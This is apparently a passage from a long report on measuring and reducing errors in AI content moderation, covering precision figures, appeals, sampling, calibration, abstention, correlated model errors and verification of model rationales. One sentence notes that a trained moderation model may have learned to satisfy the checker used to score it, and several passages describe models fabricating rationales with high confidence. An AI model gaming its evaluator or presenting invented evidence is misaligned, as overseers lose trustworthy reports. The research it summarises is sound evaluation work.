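Outside its EU filings, Meta publishes a precision figure with a much clearer method. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff sample content that Facebook or Instagram has acted on and label each item as violating or not. Sometimes two people label an item, and a third decides if they disagree. The figure includes decisions by human reviewers as well as software, so it is not an error rate for LLMs. It covers "the majority" of enforcement actions under Meta's rules. It measures decisions about content, so it does not show what share of banned accounts were wrongly banned.

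For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported a precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta mistakenly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced, yet about one removal in ten was wrong, which illustrates the base-rate problem. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in that quarter. At the end of June 2026, precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

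Those averages can hide much worse results for particular rules. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter, but on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Suppose it removed 300 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and 8 million alleged threats with 60% precision. Overall precision would be 91%, although four in ten accusations of making threats would be false. Meta says it measures precision separately for each type of harm when it estimates the number of mistakes, so it could publish those figures too.

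Averages over time can also hide a short rise in errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives during "a very brief period" in late 2025.

The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) reports that Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts said the company's new AI tools found 10% more violations than human moderators and made 13% fewer mistakes. These figures are averages from Meta's internal tests, according to heise online, which cites the Financial Times. Neither article gives the human moderators' error rate, so readers cannot convert the 13% into a number of mistakes. The articles also don't explain who decided what counted as a mistake or which posts the tests covered.

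Both claims could be true even if the AI wrongly flagged more posts than human reviewers did. Suppose human reviewers judge 2,000 posts, of which 200 break a rule. They catch 140, miss 60 and wrongly flag 40 others, making 100 mistakes. An AI that catches 10% more violations finds 154 and misses 46. If it makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, it makes 87, of which 41 are wrongful flags, one more than the human reviewers made. If "mistakes" means only wrongful flags, the 13% figure is much more reassuring for users.

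### Why appeals cannot supply the error rate

Successful appeals are the most visible evidence of mistakes. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in the DSA's first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026). Independent bodies that settle disputes outside the courts overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026). But the people who bring such disputes are a small and unusual group. TikTok reinstated 8.4 million of the 175.3 million videos it removed worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.8%, according to figures in Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*.

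Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, users appeal 100 of the removals, and the platform reverses 30. Without further assumptions, the share of removals that were wrong could be below 3%, the share of removals reversed, or above 30%, the share of appeals that succeeded.

The 3% is a minimum only if every reversal was correct. A hurried reviewer might restore a post that breaks the rules, or reverse a flag because its rationale is false without noticing that the verdict was right. If all 30 reversals were mistakes, the true error rate could be zero.

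The share of wrong removals could be higher than 30%, and in principle all 1,000 could have been wrong. The platform may have wrongly rejected some of the other 70 appeals, since an automated review can repeat the original mistake. Users who did not appeal may also have been wronged more often than those who did, since a user who broke no rule may not appeal if they don't understand the notice or expect to lose.

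Changes in appeals can still help locate a problem. Davy reports that Meta's actions against nudity roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. Total appeals stayed level, but successful ones more than doubled. He takes this as a sign that at least some of the extra removals were unjustified. That is reasonable, although more lenient appeal reviewers could have produced the same pattern. Davy also complained that Meta published no direct estimate of precision. Meta has since published one.

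### Measuring the rate with a random sample

To measure precision directly, a platform can draw flagged items at random and have people judge them afresh, whether or not anyone appealed. The uncertainty depends mainly on the sample size. If n is the number of items and p the share judged correct, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 1,000 labelled items and a precision of 90%, the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points. A platform would need 200,000 labelled items to reach that margin for each of ten rules in each of twenty languages. Labelling that many is expensive, but large platforms remove far more posts than that.

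The labellers should work independently of the team whose system they are checking, see the conversation around a post, and not know the model's verdict or rationale. Meta's precision samples contain only content it has already acted on, so labellers who know how the sample was drawn also know every verdict. Mixing in posts that the system cleared would hide the verdicts.

Such posts are also necessary for measuring recall, which is much harder. In the original example, the model missed 50 violations among 989,060 unflagged posts, or about one in 20,000, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain half a missed violation on average. Engineers can sample more heavily from posts that the model scored just below the threshold, then weight the results to reflect how common such posts are. They also need to sample the posts that the filter discarded, or they will overlook the violations among them.

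Labelling errors matter most when violations are rare. If labellers misjudge 1% of posts in either direction, a true prevalence of 0.1% will look like 1.1%, and about 90% of the posts labelled as violations will be harmless. Small changes in labelling can also shift the results. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributed to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

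Meta announced in March 2026 that it would also use AI to help measure prevalence. This could make much larger samples affordable. But if the measuring model and the model that removes posts mistake the same jokes for threats, those jokes will be counted as real violations. People would still need to label a random part of the sample to detect errors the two models share.

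## When a model's confidence can guide the decision

A random sample shows how many of a platform's flags are wrong, but not which ones. If a score could identify the doubtful verdicts, software could pass those to people and act on the rest. Engineers call such a score "confidence", but they use the word for three different measurements.

### Probability, stated certainty and agreement

Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to its answer as the next token, given everything before it, including any rationale the model has just written. An example is the p(Y) that TikTok computes from the raw scores for Yes and No. If a model has wrongly written that the coach threatens the children in his video, "violation" is almost certain to follow, and its probability can be 0.99.

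Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, tested how closely a model's verdict follows its rationale. Using three Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters and a public moderation dataset from OpenAI, they replaced each rationale with one that the model had written about a different text with the opposite verdict. The verdict flipped in 92% to 100% of cases, and the probability of the new verdict was still extremely close to 1. Because the new rationale described the wrong text, this probability reflected only how clearly the rationale pointed to a verdict.

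Stated confidence is the certainty a model expresses in its output, such as "confidence: 9 out of 10". The model generates the 9 like any other token, so it can attach a 9 to a fabricated claim. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found that two LLMs tended to state high confidence even when their answers were factually wrong. The researchers traced this overconfidence to a small set of model components. Adjusting these components while the models ran made the stated confidence more accurate.

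Agreement is the share of repeated runs, or of different models, that return the same verdict. It measures how stable the verdict is. Koenecke and colleagues found Whisper's invented sentences by comparing runs, which can expose invented text that varies from run to run. This method cannot detect invented text that is already in the input the runs share. If a transcript wrongly contains "he killed a number of people", all ten runs may return "violation" and quote the sentence.

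### Calibration error

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match observed accuracy, so that a model is right about 90% of the time when its score is 0.9. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort decisions into bands by score and find the gap in each band between the average score and the share of correct decisions. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more decisions:

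ECE = Σ (decisions in band / all decisions) × |share correct − average score|

The table shows 1,000 invented decisions.

| Score | Decisions | Average score | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98–1.00 | 400 | 0.99 | 384 (96%) | 0.03 |
| 0.90–0.98 | 300 | 0.95 | 255 (85%) | 0.10 |
| 0.70–0.90 | 200 | 0.80 | 140 (70%) | 0.10 |
| 0.50–0.70 | 100 | 0.60 | 55 (55%) | 0.05 |

ECE = 0.4 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.067

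On average, the scores are 6.7 percentage points away from the model's real accuracy. In this example, they are too high in every band, so the model is overconfident.

Scores can have a low ECE and still not help anyone find the errors. The model in the table is right 83.4% of the time, so if it gave every decision a score of 0.834, its ECE would be zero, but correct and incorrect decisions would have the same score.

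Measurements in 2024 already showed overconfidence in guard models, the LLMs that screen what people type into a chatbot and what it replies. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 12 public datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) of any model was 14.4% for users' messages and 11.4% for chatbots' replies. ECE also varied greatly between datasets, and Llama-Guard's was 9.0% on one set of messages and 68.1% on another.

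*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) also found overconfidence in six general-purpose models, though all six were older open models. The models judged about 1,400 English texts, roughly half of them harmful, from seven public datasets. Their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.126 to 0.368. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest ECE and flagged 85% of the harmless texts. Its ECE was 0.030 on harmful texts and 0.730 on harmless ones, so the overall figure greatly understated the problem for people who had broken no rule.

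A simple correction called temperature scaling removes much of this error. Engineers divide the model's raw scores by a number T, chosen on labelled cases, before converting them into a probability. With T = 4, for example, a probability of 0.99 becomes about 0.76. The best values of T for Hu's six models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and they cut ECE to between a third and a sixth of its original size. But temperature scaling doesn't change the model's verdicts or the ranking of its decisions by confidence.

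### When the model writes a rationale first

When a model writes a rationale, token probability can become almost useless as a sign of doubt. Yaldiz and colleagues had their models reason about each moderation text 64 times, and between 94.6% and 99.8% of the answers had a probability above 0.99, whether right or wrong.

One training method taught the models to give a verdict immediately, while another rewarded correct verdicts after written reasoning. For the largest model, the second method gave slightly higher accuracy (88.8% versus 88.1%) but also a higher expected calibration error (ECE), at 10.7% versus 3.9%. Because the models differed in how they were trained as well as in whether they reasoned, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the written reasoning. A modified version of the second method, which taught the model to be less certain when it was wrong, reduced ECE to 7.1%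 at about the same accuracy.

A model that reasons before deciding does not always give extreme scores. Hu included a version of Llama-3.1-8B that another developer had retrained to reason first. It was right 81.5% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.109. If nearly all its scores had been close to 1, its ECE would have been at least about 0.17.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, reached a more favourable result for rationales by measuring agreement between repeated responses. They trained an older model, Llama-2-7B, on 18 tasks, once with answers alone and once with rationales before the answers. They then sampled ten responses to each question and measured confidence as the share that gave the most common answer. Rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks but improved calibration on 12. Accuracy and calibration both improved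 most in mathematics. None of the tasks was moderation.

The two sets of results are compatible. A single rationale usually supports one verdict firmly, so the model then gives that verdict a high probability. Ten rationales for a borderline post may support different verdicts, and the split vote reveals uncertainty that no single rationale shows. A platform that wants both an explanation and a useful score could therefore take the score from a separate run that asks only for the verdict, or from the vote across several complete runs. It would need to test which works better on its own posts.

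### Choosing when to abstain

Abstention means that the system declines to decide and passes the case on, usually to a person. A platform can set it up in four steps:

1. It sets a target, for example that no more than 5% of automatic decisions may be wrong.
2. It draws a random sample of recent cases and has people label them without showing them the model's verdicts.
3. It sorts the cases by score and finds the lowest threshold at which the decisions above it meet the target.
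4. It checks that threshold on a second labelled sample, then lets the model decide cases above it and passes on the rest.

The 1,000 decisions in the table above give these options:

| Threshold | Share decided automatically | Share of those that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 16.6% |
| 0.70 | 90% | 13.4% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 8.7% |
| 0.98 | 40% | 4.0% |

Only the 0.98 threshold meets the 5% target, and it leaves 60% of cases for people to decide. That result rests on 16 errors in 400 decisions, so the true error rate could be as high as about 6%. To be reasonably certain of meeting the target, the platform would need a larger sample or a stricter threshold. If it had trusted the model's scores instead, it might have chosen 0.90. The average score above that threshold is 0.973, which implies an error rate of 2.7%.

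The target should also apply separately to "violation" verdicts, because when violations are rare, a large share of flags can be wrong even if the overall error rate is low. How low the target should be depends on the penalty.

Hu measured the same trade-off on real texts. The table shows each model's share of wrong verdicts when it decided every text, and when it decided only the 80% or 50% on which it was most confident.

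| Model | All texts | Top 80% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

Abstention helped every model, but only one got its error rate below 5%, and it had to abstain on half the texts. If a platform received 100 million videos a day, a filter discarded 97.5% of them, and the model abstained on half of the rest, people would still have to review 1.25 million videos a day. OLMo-2-7B improved least, although its ECE was almost the lowest of the six, because its confidence scores separated right verdicts from wrong ones poorly. Temperature scaling cannot fix that.

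Hu also compared the three kinds of confidence. For all six models, token probability was best at ranking wrong verdicts below right ones. Agreement across five runs was generally the worst, perhaps partly because five runs allow few distinct scores. Stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability for every model, but it ranked the verdicts less well. Ranking matters more for setting a threshold, because the labelled cases show the real error rate even if the scores are poorly calibrated. But some providers hide token probabilities. OpenAI's interface hid them for GPT-5.4 mini, so stated confidence was the only score Hu could report for that model.

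A threshold limits the average error rate but does not protect any particular user from a wrong decision. If a model invents a threat and gives its verdict a confidence of 0.99, the case is above the threshold, so no person reviews it. Like other accuracy tests, comparing verdicts with the labelled sample does not detect false rationales for correct verdicts.

### Estimating correctness from outside

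A platform that buys a moderation service may receive only a verdict, with no usable score. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) proposes a second model that receives the text and the verdict and estimates whether the verdict is right. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, designed the method for services whose privacy rules prevent staff from reading users' messages. The second model learns from labelled texts from other sources.

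The tests covered three guard models and 13 datasets of harmful requests, attempts to manipulate AI systems, and harmless messages. Each test used a dataset that had been left out of the training. The guard models were right 58%, 68% and 69% of the time on average. GPT-5.4, given instructions and ten labelled examples, correctly classified their verdicts as right or wrong up to 84%, 79% and 83% of the time, respectively.

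Part of this gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger moderator. With only two possible verdicts, judging that "safe" is wrong is the same as answering "unsafe". A comparison with GPT-5.4 judging the texts directly would show how much the first verdict contributes.

GPT-5.4 gave no probabilities, so Faulkner and colleagues used smaller models to test abstention. Without abstention, between 33% and 44% of the guard models' verdicts were wrong. To reduce that error rate to 10%, the best of the smaller models could accept only 24% to 36% of the verdicts. These shares come from the test results, so a threshold fixed in advance might do worse. In a stricter privacy setting, the second model received only a scrambled numerical summary of each text. At the same 10% error rate, it could accept 14.4% of one guard model's verdicts and less than 2% of the others'.

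The estimates were also poorly calibrated on unfamiliar datasets, with an expected calibration error of at least 0.206. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend the method for ranking decisions and choosing when to abstain, but warn against reading its scores as estimates of accuracy. They did not test the method on social media posts.

### When the threshold stops working

The error rate measured on labelled cases applies only while new cases resemble them. Suppose that 350 of the 400 decisions above the 0.98 threshold concern English posts and include 7 errors, while the other 50 concern Arabic posts and include 9. The error rate is 4% overall, but 2% for English posts and 18% for Arabic posts. If Arabic posts later make up half the decisions above the threshold, the overall rate rises to 10%, even if the model is unchanged.

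The threshold can also fail if violations are rarer on the platform than among the labelled cases, because a larger share of flags will then be wrong. A new policy can make old labels wrong. If a platform starts to allow joking threats between friends, flagging them becomes an error, but the model's scores may stay the same. Even a trivial change to the prompt can change which errors the model makes. Hu swapped the letters A and B that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". Before the swap, Gemma-2-9B wrongly flagged 26% of acceptable actions in a set of moral judgements and missed 6% of unacceptable ones. Afterwards, it wrongly flagged 4% and missed 46%.

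A platform therefore needs fresh labelled samples after every change to the model, prompt or policy, and regularly in between, with enough cases in each language to detect a failure specific to that language. A sudden change in the share of posts above the threshold can warn of a problem without any labelling, but errors above the threshold can also increase while that share stays the same.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

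A platform can punish different people depending on which of two equally accurate models it uses. For *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, a number that sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions whose accuracy was close to that of a published model. They did the same with a second classifier and kept 16 of 20 versions.

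| | First classifier (35 versions) | Second classifier (16 versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Texts on which at least two versions disagreed | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Average disagreement between two versions | 8.3% | 6.9% |

The bottom row is more relevant to a user. If a platform had happened to deploy another version of the first classifier, about one verdict in 12 would have been different. Versions of the second classifier disagreed on more than twice as large a share of racist texts as of texts hostile to women or men.

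Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases, and argue that such decisions violate freedom of expression and due process. The comparison overstates the randomness, because by their own calculation the versions split about 86% to 14% on a typical disputed text. Human reviewers disagree too, but unclear content cannot explain all of the disagreement between versions, which sometimes differed even on texts that every human annotator had labelled the same way.

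The rates may be lower on ordinary posts, because the researchers chose difficult texts. The classifiers were also an older kind that does not write rationales. Still, a platform cannot defend a disputed verdict by citing the model's accuracy, because an equally accurate model would have given the opposite verdict.

Generative models add another source of variation, since they can give different answers to the same prompt. A platform can largely remove this variation by having the model always choose the most probable next token. Hu's models ran this way, and their error rates barely changed between runs. But a repeatable verdict can be just as arbitrary, because a retrained model might reverse it.

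### Why agreement is weak evidence

If three models each wrongly flag 10% of permitted posts and their errors are independent, only 0.1% of those posts will be flagged by all three. If the models always make the same mistakes, the figure is still 10%.

The results of Gomez and colleagues allow a rough estimate for moderation models trained on the same data. On Social Bias Frames, a collection of texts that often express prejudice indirectly, the published model was wrong 35.9% of the time, and two versions disagreed on 8.7% of texts. If both versions were as accurate as the published model, then

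share on which both are wrong = 35.9% − 8.7%/2 ≈ 31.6%

One version therefore shared about 88% of the other's errors. When the two agreed, they were wrong 34.6% of the time, hardly better than the 35.9% for one version alone. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong about 24% of the time when they agreed.

Models from different developers probably share fewer mistakes than models from the same developer, but their mistakes are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian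 Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

These percentages do not apply directly to moderation, because when the only answers are "violation" and "no violation", two models that are both wrong about a post always agree. The more relevant figure is how often both models are wrong about the same posts, which a platform can measure on labelled cases for each language and rule.

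A model also looks more accurate than it is when the model grading it makes the same errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high because the key contained some of the same mistakes. Meta's plan to use AI in measuring prevalence carries the same risk. It still makes sense to send a post to a person when two models disagree, but their agreement is a poor reason to skip human review.

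## Checking the model's claims against the content

A vote among models can discard correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, far more than the majority vote got right, but the votes alone could not show which model to believe. In moderation, a checker can often find out by looking in the post for the words, objects and acts that a model's rationale mentions.

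Even the model that wrote a rationale may find its mistakes by checking its claims against the content. *VeriHarness* (2026), a study of how AI systems can check their work on long tasks, explains that a checker can focus on one claim and look up evidence that the first attempt missed. But a blind spot shared by the first attempt and the check can persist if the checker never examines the claim or the available evidence cannot settle it.

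### The order of the checks

A platform could put a "violation" verdict through seven steps before acting on it:

1. Save the original item and the context the model received.
2. Split the rationale into single factual claims.
3. Search the item for every quotation, word for word.
4. Return to the original audio, video or language for any claim that rests on a transcript, sampled frames or a translation.
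5. Test each element of the rule separately.
6. Look for an innocent reading of the post.
7. Block enforcement if any claim that the verdict needs has failed.

Most of the evidence for these steps comes from outside content moderation.

Saving the item matters because the coach may edit his caption or delete the video before anyone checks the verdict. The record should contain the original file, any replies and account history included in the prompt, and the transcript and frames the model received.

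Suppose the rationale for his post reads: "The caption says 'We're going to kill them on Saturday'. The video shows children. The user threatens to kill the children." It contains four claims:

- The caption contains the quoted words.
- The video shows children.
- "Them" means the children in the video.
- The coach means the words as a threat.

The last two claims come from a single sentence. The splitter must not set that sentence aside as analysis, because it contains the accusation. The program should also mark which claims the verdict depends on. If the rationale gave the wrong colour for the team's shirts, the platform should remove that detail from any notice, but the mistake would not affect whether the caption is a threat.

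### Matching quotations

A program can search the content for a quotation without a language model. In *VetScore* (2026), an evaluation of answers to veterinary questions, 93% of the excerpts that Gemini 3.1 Pro quoted matched the source exactly, compared with 42% for Mistral Small 4. Mistral Small 4 fabricated more than 14% of its excerpts, but most mismatches were accurate paraphrases or differed only in formatting. The program should therefore ignore trivial differences, such as line breaks and quotation mark style, when it compares the words.

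Accepting near matches is riskier. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that assesses whether research papers are new, and it scores quotations with the ratio

similarity = 2M / T

where M is the number of matching words or punctuation marks and T is the total number in both texts. Suppose a user writes "I will not kill you" and the model quotes "I will kill you". Four words match out of nine in total, so the similarity is 8/9, or 0.89, although the missing word reverses the meaning. A moderation system should require an exact match. If an accurate paraphrase fails, the platform can ask the model for the original words.

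The program should also record where the words appear and who wrote them. Otherwise a woman who posts a screenshot of abuse she received could fail the check, because the abusive words really are in her post.

The coach's quotation passes, but it does not show whom he means by "them". *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured this kind of gap in clinical answers, counting only claims with at least one verified word-for-word quotation. Under a strict standard, the quotations supported 36.2% of GPT-4.1 mini's claims and 79.0% of GPT-5 mini's. Under a lenient standard, the figures were 87.4% and 99.8%. A language model judged the support, so the percentages are approximate. GPT-4.1 mini's strict rate was 44.2% for claims under 25 words and 26.2% for those of at least 35, which is an argument for splitting long claims. GPT-5 mini's rate did not fall steadily with length.

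### Going back to the original

A quotation can match a transcript even though nobody said the words, as with Whisper's invented sentences, so the platform has to check the recording, for instance by running another developer's speech recogniser on the same passage. For the post "Lo va a matar", a checker that works in Spanish should report that the sentence does not specify who or what will kill the father. For the video of the man lying on the ground, a program can extract the frames between the two sampled ones, which would show the other man running over to help.

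How the platform asks also matters. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, tested whether a model would avoid an earlier mistake if it answered again without access to the first answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer was compatible with the original error.

A narrower question worked better. The researchers identified a detail that would distinguish two competing answers and asked a fresh model about that detail without showing it either answer. They finalized its report before working out which answer it supported. In 25 of 30 combinations of model and dataset, this check withdrew approval from wrong answers more often than from correct ones. For the boy with the corner flag, a platform could ask "What is the boy holding, and what is at the top of it?" instead of "Is the boy holding a rifle?"

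The checker should receive each claim without the rest of the rationale. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) tested a checking model on answers whose rationales the researchers had corrupted. In an audit of 42 valid corruptions, the checker still approved 16 of the outputs. In 13 other cases, the checker rejected a correct answer because of its corrupted rationale.

### Testing the rule and looking for an innocent reading

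*MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (2025) shows how to split a rule into elements. One of its rules forbids pictures of people or animals with bloody injuries that seem about to kill them. A language model splits this rule into three conditions: a person or animal is visible, the body shows bloody injuries, and the injuries seem likely to cause imminent death. A picture breaks the rule only if it meets all three. In the paper's examples, GPT-4o made mistakes when it applied a complex rule as a whole but judged the separate conditions correctly.

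A simplified rule on death threats might require that a post mentions killing, that the target is a real person, and that the writer appears to mean it. The coach's caption mentions killing, and its target is still real after someone corrects the model's mistake about who it is, since the opposing players are real people and probably children too. The verdict therefore depends on whether he appears to mean it, and the quotation and the correct target aren't enough to determine that.

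*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined models that grade the work of AI agents and found that they can misjudge a single condition in two ways. They may accept partial evidence or add requirements that are not in the rule. In content moderation, a model could treat the word "kill" as enough to establish a threat, or require a named weapon when the rule does not. Strictness can also vary by task. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding work but more permissive with research work, so platforms have to test a checker on their own rules.

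Reasoning is especially hard to check when it depends on several interacting factors, as in the coach's case, where the sport, his tone and the first sentence of the caption all help to show what he means. In *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025), models that checked medical reasoning did worst where factors interacted. The study also reports that checkers were often more than 70% accurate even where fewer than half of the original answers were right. This is less impressive given that a checker that rejected every answer would also have been right more than half the time.

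The checker needs a way to report that information is missing. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a moderation benchmark that splits rules into small conditions, tests whether models can tell if a case can be decided or lacks critical context. Some of its tests omit either the picture or the accompanying text.

Checking each statement in a rationale also cannot reveal what the rationale leaves out. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people and models both had more trouble noticing a missing premise than a contradiction or a fabrication. The rationale about the coach's post omits "Proud of these kids", so the search for an innocent reading should start from the post itself. A model that has not been given the rationale can write the most plausible harmless explanation, here that the coach expects his team to win on Saturday. The caption and the football kit support that reading, and nothing in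 the post contradicts it.

### Blocking the penalty

An ordinary program should make the final check, so that a persuasive rationale cannot override a failed check. *OpenNovelty* uses a similar rule. If its model labels a novelty claim as refuted by an earlier paper but the software cannot verify the supporting evidence, the software changes the label to "cannot refute". A similar program would block the removal of the coach's video because the claim about his target failed, even though the quotation passed.

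A post may still be harmful when the model's claim about it fails the check, because a correct verdict can come with a false rationale. The platform can let the model write one more rationale or pass the case to a person. It should not let the model keep trying until a rationale passes. If a false claim has a 5% chance of passing each time, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts.

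### Separating description from judgement

One tested design uses one model to describe a post's picture and another to judge the post. *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that hides unwanted posts on Xiaohongshu and Zhihu, two Chinese platforms. Users set their own rules, such as one against content that causes anxiety about appearance. A vision-language model describes the picture in a fixed format, with instructions to leave a field empty rather than guess. Another model judges the post using that description, the post's text and the user's rules. Its prompt allows it to cite only actual text and recorded visual features, and forbids it to apply a rule that it can match only by inference.

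The researchers tested versions of the system on 473 deliberately confusing posts, of which 92 should have been blocked.

| System | Correctly blocked (of 92) | Wrongly blocked (of 381) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, text only | 68 | 202 | 25.2% |
| One model, text and picture | 80 | 324 | 19.8% |
| Separate describer and judge | 80 | 52 | 60.6% |
| Separate design without pictures | 13 | 6 | 68.4% |

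The separate design made 84% fewer wrongful blocks than a single model that handled both text and pictures, and it caught the same number of unwanted posts. The paper's headline reduction of 74.3% is relative to the text-only model. It is unclear whether the single model's prompt also banned inference, so the prompt may explain part of the 84% reduction. The correct labels were also debatable, since two experts initially agreed on only 78.9% of the posts and settled the rest by discussion.

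As with U-CoT+, the judge cannot correct a wrong description, because it does not receive the picture. Zhang and colleagues evaluated the verdicts but not the accuracy of the descriptions. A platform that adopts this design should still check the description against the picture.

In at least one case, the separate design also confused mentioning something with doing it. A user had asked to block gender-related "flame wars", and the system hid a post that criticised people for starting pointless flame wars about the film *Barbie*.

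### Arguing for both readings

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained a model called ARBITER to screen requests to chatbots rather than social media posts. ARBITER writes one short argument that a request is safe and another that it is unsafe, then compares them and returns a verdict. If the verdict is "unsafe", it also lists the words it treats as evidence.

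XSTest is a test that includes harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. On it, ARBITER wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless requests and caught 97% of the harmful ones. But on AEGIS 2.0, a dataset this version had not trained on, it wrongly flagged 38.5% of the safe requests. So the model can write out an innocent reading of a request and still give it too little weight.

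Much of ARBITER's performance depends on a change in training. Standard training gives every token equal weight, so the long arguments count for far more than the one-word verdict. Islam and colleagues instead averaged the errors separately for the reasoning, verdict, evidence and formatting, then combined the averages. With standard training, the two-argument method classified requests worse than a version without reasoning in eight of nine comparisons. With the new training, the two-argument method beat a single line of reasoning in seven of nine, but the median gain was only 0.4 F1 points. The comparison did not include a version with the new training and no reasoning, so it does not show how much the arguments contributed.

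The arguments are also an unreliable record of the decision. Two annotators read 200 of ARBITER's responses, and in about 15% of them the verdict did not match the conclusion of the written comparison.

### Rewarding a closer look

Wang, Zhao and colleagues tried to make the original rationale more accurate with a training method called TCG-RL. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The model can crop, resize or rotate a meme before it answers. It earns rewards for the correct format, the correct verdict and a high visual evidence score. A further reward depends on the difference

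Δ = evidence score of the new rationale − evidence score of a reference rationale written without tools

The model gains a fixed reward if Δ is clearly positive, loses the same amount if Δ is clearly negative, and otherwise gets nothing. Using a tool therefore earns a reward only if the description improves.

The table gives accuracy and then the visual evidence score for the 7-billion-parameter model. Thyme, the earlier tool-using method, does not reward grounding directly.

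| Dataset | Direct reasoning | Thyme | TCG-RL without the Δ reward | TCG-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-C | 66.4 / 73.3 | 78.9 / 71.4 | 74.8 / 81.9 | 78.0 / 94.5 |
| Harm-P | 56.9 / 76.4 | 65.1 / 76.2 | 64.5 / 88.1 | 65.3 / 97.0 |
| MAMI | 71.4 / 81.4 | 78.3 / 80.7 | 78.2 / 90.0 | 77.3 / 97.8 |
| PrideMM | 60.2 / 75.7 | 74.6 / 77.5 | 71.8 / 86.7 | 76.8 / 95.8 |

On Harm-C, the share of unsupported visual facts fell from about 27% to under 6%, and accuracy stayed close to Thyme's. These results probably overstate the improvement. Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained the model on the same score they used to evaluate it, so it may have learned partly to satisfy the checker.

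A model's rationale can also avoid errors by being vague. TCG-RL reaches the right verdict on the meme about drinking bleach, which Thyme wrongly cleared, but its rationale mentions only "a product". The rationale contains no false detail, but it doesn't say that the product is bleach, the fact that makes the meme dangerous.

The reference rationale comes from the model before this training, so a positive Δ may reflect the model's general improvement rather than the tool it used.

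TCG-RL did less to stop models from misinterpreting what they had described correctly. A model could still describe the coach's video accurately but name the wrong target. Compared with direct reasoning, TCG-RL raised the safety attribution score, which measures how well models avoid this error, from 80.7 to 82.7 on Harm-C and from 76.6 to 76.8 on Harm-P, with larger gains on the other two datasets.

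None of these three papers tested its design on a platform's enforcement decisions. Zhang and colleagues came closest, with a seven-day trial in which 19 volunteers encountered 66,603 posts in their own feeds. They reported a precision of 96.5%, but counted every block that the user did not appeal as correct. ARBITER and TCG-RL used only fixed datasets. TikTok's two-stage system ran on live traffic, but it writes no rationales. *VLM as Policy* (2025) reports a large online experiment with KuaiMod, a moderation system for short videos that reasons step by step. The results concern moderation performance and do not establish whether the model's reasons were true.

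### How much a second check can remove

In the earlier example of one million posts, the model produced 950 true flags and 9,990 false ones. Let a be the share of true flags that pass a second check, and b the share of false flags that pass. Precision is then

950a / (950a + 9,990b)

The table assumes that 95% of true flags pass.

| False flags that pass | True flags left | False flags left | Precision |
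|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 903 | about 500 | 64% |
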